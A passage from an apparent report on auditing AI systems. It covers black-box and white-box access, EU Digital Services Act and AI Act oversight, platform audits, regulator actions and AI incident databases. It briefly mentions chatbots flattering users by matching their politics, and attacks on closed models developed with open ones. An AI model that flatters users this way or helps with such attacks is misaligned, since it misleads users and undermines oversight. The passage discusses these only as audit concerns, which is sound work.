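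If the reporters had requested only the scores, they could have shown that immigrants ranked higher, but the city might have replied that other differences between the groups explained it. With the full model, they could test that explanation by changing one input at a time. This method can produce profiles that match almost no real person, however, such as someone who has just arrived in the country but has a long local work history. The training data were also a problem, which testing the model could not fix. If caseworkers had investigated some groups more than others, the scores could have reflected whom caseworkers suspected as well as who had broken the rules.

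Rotterdam had stopped using the model after earlier criticism, two years before the investigation appeared. But the reporters showed publicly how such a model ranked people, which few welfare recipients could have discovered for themselves. The city also deserves some credit for disclosing far more to them than most public bodies would.

### A 2026 audit of AI agents

Researchers now use paired inputs to test AI agents, which make choices and carry out tasks for people. In November 2026, Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for stereotypes in agents' everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turn them into situations with two reasonable options. In one, a parent chooses between giving a feverish child medicine and calling a nurse. The groups being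 compared differed by race, gender identity or political views. The model played 20 fictional people from each group and chose an option for each person, and everyone in a test faced the same situation.

The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose an option. For example, if 18 of 20 male personas (90%) and 9 of 20 female personas (45%) chose to call the nurse, the gap would be 45 percentage points. They kept 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. Some patterns recurred across cases. For example, in 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas.

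The researchers searched for bias deliberately, and could generate up to three more situations if the first showed no gap, so the figure of 506 does not measure how often AI agents are biased. They tested 804 pairings of an activity with a group characteristic. If the model had no biases, four attempts at the usual 5% significance level would produce a false finding in up to about 19% of pairings, or roughly 150. Chance could therefore account for a substantial minority of the 506, but probably not most of them.

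The test also shows how the model behaves when told to play a particular person. An agent that works for a real Native American user might behave differently, especially if it doesn't know the user's race. The results apply most directly to companies and researchers who use AI personas in place of human survey respondents.

The researchers also asked 500 members of the public which cases most deserved a review. This is an inexpensive way to let people outside the field help set an audit's priorities, but the participants had stereotypes of their own. Female personas were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that the model made women look too fearful, while another thought the behaviour was realistic.

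### Is black-box access enough?

COMPAS, Gender Shades and the 2026 study all produced useful findings although the auditors never saw inside the system. The case that Casper and colleagues make against relying on black-box access has five main premises:

1. A rigorous audit has to look for rare and severe failures and explain their causes, as well as measure ordinary performance.
2. An AI system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so an auditor who only asks questions can prove that a fault exists but can't prove that it doesn't.
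3. Auditors who can see or change the model's internals can find faults that questions alone would probably miss.
4. Some faults are in the training data, the development process or the way people use the system, so an auditor also needs data and documents.
5. A weak audit can do harm, because it gives the public and regulators false confidence.

If an auditor puts 3,000 randomly chosen questions to a chatbot and finds no dangerous answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such questions is below about 0.1%. That could still mean a thousand dangerous answers per million questions. The test also provides little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose questions at random.

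For the third premise, Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but can never cover every topic. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter users this way, because it would have nothing to adapt its answers to. For the fourth premise, they cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

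The third premise is less secure than the others. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Researchers used open models to develop some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on the closed models. An outsider can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access without the company's permission.

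Companies object that an auditor with more access could leak the model or its trade secrets. A leak could harm the public if it let people misuse a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues suggest three protections. A company could let auditors run tests on the model's internals through a controlled interface, without copying its weights. It could host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear sites admit international inspectors. Or it could bind them with confidentiality agreements backed by penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

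These answers are reasonable but incomplete. In 2024 nobody had yet built an interface that was both secure and flexible enough for every test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let selected evaluators work inside their companies, so the security problem seems manageable for a few trusted people, but it would be harder to manage for every newspaper and university that asks. A journalist who accepts a confidentiality agreement covering the findings also gives up the freedom to publish them, which is the main advantage of being an outsider.

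Cost is a further objection, and it matters most to auditors with little money. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because it is cheap. An auditor can use the same test on several companies' systems and repeat it after an update, even if the developer has rebuilt the model. Training data or source code alone would be a weaker basis for an audit, because the same data or code can produce models that behave quite differently.

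Cen and Alur would base any further access for auditors on the question they have to answer. They treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a rule, such as a maximum difference between two groups' selection rates, decides how much risk of a false accusation is acceptable, and works out what evidence could show a breach. Answers to well-chosen queries may be enough to test a rule about outcomes, but an auditor who wants to know what the developer intended needs documents. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which helped spread angry and misleading posts. An audit of the formula might have made the company justify that choice earlier.

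Outside auditors nearly always work under the presumption that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, and they have to rely on whatever evidence they can find. This presumption gives the company a reason to reveal as little as possible, whereas having to prove compliance would give it a reason to open its records.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also accept that auditors with only black-box access can miss problems. A journalist needs only the chatbot to report that it gives wrong answers about voting, but black-box tests can't support a declaration that a model is safe, because that is a claim about everything the model might do.

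### Researchers' right to platform data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some outside auditors a right to data that companies could otherwise withhold. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

Article 40 offers two routes to platform data. Researchers and non-profit organisations can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, a researcher must apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to become a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.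 The project must concern risks to society in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or what the platform does to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't hold the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

Researchers had a legal route to internal data but mostly could not use it until the European Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025. The rules took effect on 29 October and set out how researchers apply and how regulators and platforms must respond. Ireland's regulator does much of the work because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there.

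The first enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get such data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstacles to researchers' access. These cases show that platforms resisted even requests for public data, which are less intrusive than requests for internal data. A legal right to internal data will help little if regulators take many months to approve a project or platforms routinely claim that the data are secret.

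Hartmann and colleagues want Article 40's right to platform data extended to investigative journalists and more civil society groups, who can't easily qualify as vetted researchers. They also point out that the EU AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable access to AI systems. A university team can apply for data on how a huge social network recommends videos, but to study a hiring tool or a welfare model like Rotterdam's, it still depends on goodwill, a records request or a leak.

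### Which audits lead to change

Access alone doesn't make an audit effective. Birhane and colleagues compared different kinds of auditor and judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to lawsuits, new rules and changes at large technology companies, including a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing ads.

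Civil society groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The state had used an algorithm to calculate the cuts. In the UK, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped end the use of an algorithm that set students' exam grades and another that sorted visa applications.

The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Academics usually aimed to publish a paper and rarely asked for a concrete change. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic studies that tested a product, model or algorithm. Some audits besides Gender Shades had clear effects. After two researchers audited 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures used to train AI, its creators withdrew it.

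This comparison probably makes journalists look more effective than they are. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic studies but examined only two newsrooms, both prominent and known for this kind of work. A random sample of newspaper investigations into AI would surely include many that changed nothing. Journalists also tend to report the consequences of their own stories, while a university audit may influence a product years later without anyone recording the connection.

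Birhane and colleagues think an audit's success depends more on what the auditor does before and after the test than on the type of auditor or the timing of the audit. The effective audits usually began with a harm that the people affected had reported, named a particular system, asked for a specific remedy and reached someone who could impose it. Academics could do most of this, perhaps by working with a newsroom or a legal charity. The partners would benefit too, since many civil society groups campaign well but lack the technical staff for complex statistical analysis.

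After a narrow audit, a company may fix the reported fault and leave the wider problem alone. For example, a face-analysis company can collect more photographs of darker-skinned women without asking who buys its software. Auditors who want broader change have to demand it explicitly, and they may need moral or legal arguments that software tests can't provide.

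## Regulators, approved bodies and audits required by European law

Like journalists, regulators can publish the faults they find in an AI system, but they can also demand the company's files, order a repair or take the system off the market. But regulators don't always examine systems themselves. European law uses three arrangements, which differ in who examines the system and who chooses the examiner.

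| Arrangement | Example | Who examines | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator inspects | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluates a general-purpose model | Its staff, or outside experts | The Commission |
| The regulator relies on hired auditors | Yearly audits of very large online platforms | An audit firm | The platform |
| The regulator checks the auditors | National authorities approve and monitor notified bodies | The notified body | Usually the company that built the system |

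### Most high-risk systems need no outside assessor

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are intended for use in eight sensitive areas that the Act lists in an annex. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 43*, a page from the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out who does the assessment.

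| Area | Example | Who assesses the system before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising faces in a crowd | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards used |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety controls for an electricity supply | The provider |
| Education | Grading exams | The provider |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | The provider |
| Essential services | Deciding who is eligible for benefits | The provider |
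| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is | The provider |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications | The provider |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research the law | The provider |
| Regulated products | Software in a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore assess its own product. It checks that it has a proper system for managing quality, that its technical file shows how the software meets the requirements, and that it built the software as the file describes. No outsider has to review this before the sale. New York City requires an independent audit of similar software, but that audit consists of a few ratios. The European assessment also covers the data, the design and human oversight.

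Providers of biometric systems can also assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements. A provider generally needs a notified body to do the assessment if the standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them. The standards are late, so at first more biometric systems may need an outside assessor than lawmakers intended. If the system is for police or immigration authorities, the outside assessor is a public authority.

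Who assesses a regulated product containing AI depends on the older product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. The omnibus also moved machinery from the AI Act's main procedure to the product law for machinery.

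Hartmann and colleagues explain that lawmakers relied on self-assessment partly because they thought providers understood these complex systems best. They probably do, but they also lose money if the product fails. A self-assessment by the team that built a system isn't an audit, so most systems in the eight areas could reach the market without an audit. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

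### Who checks the notified bodies

A notified body has much better access than most hired auditors. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it can examine the training and test data, and on request it may receive the trained model and its parameters and test the system itself. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning after the sale.

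The provider can choose any notified body and pays for the work, so it might look for a lenient one. The main safeguard is public supervision of these bodies. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires every member state to have at least one "notifying authority", which assesses, designates and monitors them. New York's hiring law and the Illinois law on frontier developers have no equivalent. But licensing didn't prevent false readings in Gujarat, so how well this supervision works will depend largely on whether the authorities recheck some assessments or only review the bodies' paperwork.

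A small group of systems will get a more independent assessor. The group is small because few systems need an outside assessment. If a system needs one and falls under the AI Office's supervision, the provider must apply to the Commission, which gives the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer selects it, which resembles part of the Gujarat reform.

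### After the sale

The provider of a high-risk system must keep collecting evidence about how it performs in use, following a written monitoring plan, and must report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale. This authority can demand documents and training data, inspect premises and order the provider to correct or withdraw a system. It can also get source code if other evidence has proved insufficient. The authority carries out inspections itself, and the provider has no say in who does them.

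Under the omnibus, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation they need for their work, and the authority must get it from the provider if necessary. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could therefore read the tool's technical file, but it would depend on the market surveillance authority to pass the file on promptly.

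Providers can also decide that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. New York employers make a similar decision about their hiring tools, and outsiders can't tell who has made it. European law requires the provider to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus reduced the information the provider must enter but kept the registration requirement. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, and the database gives them a list of systems to check, which New York's regulator lacks. The list won't include systems whose providers ignore the rules completely.

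### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Most of this procedure does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the dates as amended by the omnibus.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
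| Telling people about AI interactions and AI-made content | Since 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for some existing systems |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the eight sensitive areas | From 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | From 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

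The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. Requiring a conformity assessment without standards or assessors would have caused confusion, but people who apply for jobs or benefits will wait at least 16 months longer for the protection.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Someone who applies for a job in 2029 could therefore be ranked by a tool that nobody ever had to assess, if its design has not changed significantly. Software changes often, so regulators will have to decide which updates are significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply,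 whether or not the design changes.

### The AI Office as an inspector

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which don't go through a conformity assessment. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Office may evaluate a model when the provider's information isn't enough to establish whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation of systemic risks.

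Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

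The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience, have such contracts. The Commission may struggle to find enough experts if it disqualifies those with contracts, but if it disregards the contracts, an evaluator may have to criticise a company whose goodwill it needs for its next project.

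The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the AI Office's first tool of choice. If the dialogues are not enough, the Office can then demand information or access, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or have a model withdrawn. A dialogue can fix a problem faster than a legal case, but it takes place in private, so a customer can't learn from it whether a model met the requirements.

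The omnibus gave the office further powers over AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and over AI built into very large platforms. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can appoint independent auditors to help. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so it would include a company's Dublin office but not its research laboratory in California.

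This work takes skilled people. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus requires the office to receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

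### What the code of practice asks of developers

The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws on frontier developers. The drafters had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

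According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Evaluators should get adequate access, for instance to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. This would often mean white-box access, but the code doesn't specify exactly how much access is enough for a particular test.

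A company can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is comparably safe to another that has already been shown to be safe. This avoids repeating an expensive test on a nearly identical model, but the company itself makes the first judgement of how similar the two models are. The second is when the company has made reasonable efforts and still can't find a suitable evaluator. This could easily happen because there are few qualified evaluators. It could also happen because the company offered too little time or access, and the AI Office would need to see the offer to tell whether that was the reason.

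During the drafting, the think tank interface, which supported compulsory outside assessment, called it arguably the most contentious measure in the code. Its *Position Statement* was partly a response to industry opposition. The exceptions may have been a concession to keep the requirement in the code.

Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the Commission. According to the omnibus, the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. The AI Office can still investigate signatories. Signatories choose and hire their own evaluators. An evaluation by the AI Office is more independent, but none is required before a release.

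### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Commission relies on hired auditors far more under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires every very large online platform and search engine to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining how it moderates content.

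The platform selects the audit firm, but the firm must have no conflict of interest, must have proven expertise in risk management and technical matters, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the audit's result. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and relevant data, including data on its algorithms, and answer the auditor's questions.

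For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion must come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify not doing so and propose another remedy. This deadline is an advantage over ordinary commercial audits, which often set none.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. The auditors included large accountancy and consulting firms, such as EY for Facebook and Instagram and FTI Consulting for X. Holistic AI, which also does many audits under New York's hiring law, audited Wikipedia. Many platforms received at least one negative conclusion, which is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A missing detail in a platform's terms can therefore affect the overall opinion as much as a serious failure to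 assess risks, so readers have to check the individual conclusions. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although the public had most reason to want an independent view of those.

Hartmann and colleagues worry about "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power over the firms that audit it. Each of the few very large platforms is a valuable client, and may also buy advice from another branch of its auditor's firm. The researchers also found the draft rules unclear about how much expertise an auditor needed and whether anyone besides the platform would check that the auditor was suitable.

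The negative conclusions show that platforms haven't simply bought approval, but not whether an auditor chosen by the Commission would have found more. Nobody has tested that with a comparison like the one in Gujarat. The Commission's own investigations are the closest thing to one. If the Commission finds a serious breach where an auditor gave a positive conclusion, that would be a good reason to doubt the auditor.

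The quality of these audits now matters for AI too. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under the omnibus, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform. The first outsider to examine such a tool may therefore be a firm that the platform selected and paid, although the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

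### Data protection and consumer authorities

Some regulators audit AI under laws written for other purposes. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several companies that make or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It published the results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. The companies took part voluntarily, although the ICO can order an audit.

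The ICO found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from details such as their names, instead of asking. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some companies did have good practices, such as monitoring their tools for accuracy and bias. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part.

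New York's bias audits would probably have missed most of this, because readers can't tell from an impact ratio whether a tool guessed who belonged to each group or kept their data for years. The ICO could also go directly to the vendors, whereas New York's law puts its duties on employers. But the ICO's published report doesn't name the companies, so job applicants can't use it to avoid a particular tool, and employers can't use it to choose a better one. The companies may have cooperated because they would stay anonymous. Those that accepted the ICO's recommendations may not have carried them out.

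The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been more confrontational. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

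The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it can apply to AI without a special law. It used the same power in its order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. The deception rule could turn a developer's statements into audit criteria. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then skips the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The rule would be less useful against a company that promised little, or one that kept its promises and still released a dangerous model, although the FTC might try to call such a release unfair.

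It is too early to call the FTC's work an audit, because the agency has published no findings. Investigators look for violations and can close a case without publishing what they found. The industry learns more about common faults from the ICO's approach, but the FTC's is better suited to companies that won't cooperate.

### Does EU law leave a gap?

All these arrangements give access to officials, or to people whom officials or companies choose. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. They want the AI Act to follow the DSA's example and open high-risk systems to outsiders as well. Their argument has four steps:

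1. A provider that assesses itself has little reason to search for every harm, since it might find that it can't sell its product.
2. Official standards can't close the gap, because they take years to write and companies learn to satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose.
3. Researchers and civil society groups can look for harms that no standard covers yet, and they often know the affected communities better than engineers do.
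4. They can do this reliably only if the law gives them access, because companies can otherwise close their systems or threaten legal action.

The third step has good support. Gender Shades exposed differences in face analysis that official US tests did not measure at the time. The researchers also cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts had passed several audits before investigative journalists helped uncover a huge fraud. They illustrate the fourth step with the group AlgorithmWatch, which stopped a study of Instagram based on volunteers' data under pressure from Facebook.

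They propose that outsiders should at least be able to query high-risk systems, with deeper access for approved researchers. They would also protect auditors from lawsuits for collecting data in the public interest, and cover the cost with public money or a fund that companies pay into.

Companies usually object that outsiders might reveal trade secrets or personal data. Hartmann and colleagues suggest non-disclosure clauses, anonymised data and a vetting process like the one for platform data. The clauses would have to leave auditors free to publish their findings. The objection is much stronger against handing over a model's weights than against letting someone test the model. Job applicants already give inputs to the tools that rank them. A researcher who submitted a thousand invented applications would learn how the tool treats different people, usually without learning how to rebuild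 it.

Another worry is that outsiders might run many tests and report only the alarming results. Hartmann and colleagues answer that other researchers could quickly check the findings, and that civil society groups have no interest in damaging their own reputations. But other researchers can check only if they have access too, and the point about reputation seems too generous, since a campaigning group can gain attention and donations from a dramatic finding. Requiring auditors to publish their methods and all their results would be a better safeguard.

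The most serious objection to the proposal by Hartmann and colleagues is that regulators can already do the job. A market surveillance authority can see documents, data and sometimes source code that a newspaper wouldn't get even under the proposal. Equality bodies can read the files, and anyone can send an authority a complaint. Hartmann and colleagues left audits by regulators outside the scope of their paper, so they don't show that official oversight will fail. They also wrote before the omnibus strengthened the AI Office. They are right that outsiders lack access, but their broader claim that EU law can't provide effective oversight is less certain.

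A power to inspect helps only if the regulator knows which systems to inspect. New York's consumer agency relied on complaints about hiring tools and received very few. European authorities could have the same problem if a small staff has to oversee hundreds of self-assessed systems. A researcher who could test those systems could send the regulator evidence of a problem, and the regulator could then use its stronger powers to find the cause.

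A right to test would be most valuable in the seven areas where providers assess themselves, and less valuable for a biometric system that a notified body has examined. The high-risk rules for these areas don't begin until December 2027, so lawmakers have time to add such a right before the first compulsory self-assessments.

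## How accountability failures are recorded and compared

To learn which audits work, people need records of the cases in which oversight failed. An accountability failure occurs when harm or a breach of the rules continues although somebody had the duty or power to act. It can happen in three ways:

- Nobody detects the problem. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid didn't track how often its facial recognition software picked out the wrong person.
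- Nobody has to answer for it. A government agency and its vendor may blame each other, or the maker of a deepfake may stay anonymous.
- Nobody corrects it. The Australian government kept using a faulty debt-recovery system, known as Robodebt, for almost three years after it came under heavy public criticism.

Testing can help detect a problem, and logs and clear contracts can help establish who caused it, but correcting it requires someone with the authority to stop the system. Knowing who is responsible often isn't enough. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and used the system led to few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws. Only 48 cases had a response on file, but the database's editors didn't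 start recording responses systematically until 2023.

### Two databases made from news reports

Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in sources, mostly news articles, and human editors turn them into short records. The editors include an event if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They record allegations without judging whether they are true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it. If an auditor finds a fault before anyone is hurt, the editors would normally record it as an "issue", not an incident, so the incident count reflects little of what the most effective audits achieve.

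The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news, then fill in details such as the country and type of harm. The software groups articles about the same event for four days. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a case may enter the monitor again when a lawsuit begins.

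These choices make a large difference to the totals. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, although the two probably draw on many of the same sources. They also searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

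Both databases miss harms that journalists don't report. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. A fatal driverless car crash in the United States will probably pass all six, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. In the AIAAIC database, another public collection, nearly 47% of incidents came from the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

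### Why counts from news reports can't give failure rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The second quantity, the failure rate, can't be determined from a count alone. If each of the six filters passes half of the harms that reach it, about 1.6% of all harms enter the database. If each passes 70%, about 12% do, and the count grows more than sevenfold even though the technology is no more dangerous.

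The number of recorded incidents also depends on the editors' effort. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records between February and April 2026, and some described older events that an editor found by searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe.

Incident counts depend partly on how much a product is used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet. But ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have more incidents than a small rival even if its products were safer.

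Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate separately how many US conversations involved people seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded badly. They estimated the number of conversations from figures on ChatGPT's users and the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of its models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
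| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | Down by about 45% |

The number of records rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by nearly half. More people still got a bad response in 2025 than in 2024, so the lower rate isn't a reason to stop worrying. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and relies on OpenAI's grading of its own models. After allowing for this uncertainty, the researchers put the chance that use grew while the failure rate fell at about 59%, and the chance that the rate rose at about 10%. The remaining 32% covers results too close to call.

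Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news doesn't solve the problem. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a burst of articles about new products would also lower that share.

### How a stricter auditor can make a system look worse

The error rate an audit reports depends partly on how thoroughly the auditor looks for errors. Suppose a benefits system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. An auditor who reads only the case files finds 10 of them, while another who also contacts the recipients finds 40. Their reports would give error rates of 1% and 4% for the same system. If two cities used the system and each hired one of these auditors, the city with the more thorough audit would appear to have worse software.

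The number of recorded failures depends partly on how thoroughly auditors look for them. In Gujarat, reported pollution rose under the reformed audits while actual pollution fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI companies' figures for banned accounts partly reflect how much they invest in detecting misuse. The Dutch Court of Audit found in 2022 that six of nine government algorithms fell short of its basic requirements, but a country that has tested no algorithms would have no such failures on record.

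Audit reports would be more useful if they all gave the sample size, the method and the auditor's access. Comparing two audits of the same decisions can also show roughly how many errors both auditors missed. If one auditor found 10 errors, the other found 40, and eight of these were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 40 / 8 = 50. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease have gone unreported. It assumes that the auditors find errors independently. In practice some errors are easy for everyone to spot, which makes the estimate too low.

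### Reports that companies must file

Journalists can report only what they find out, but the law can require a company to disclose an incident that nobody else knows about.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days |
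| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Without undue delay |

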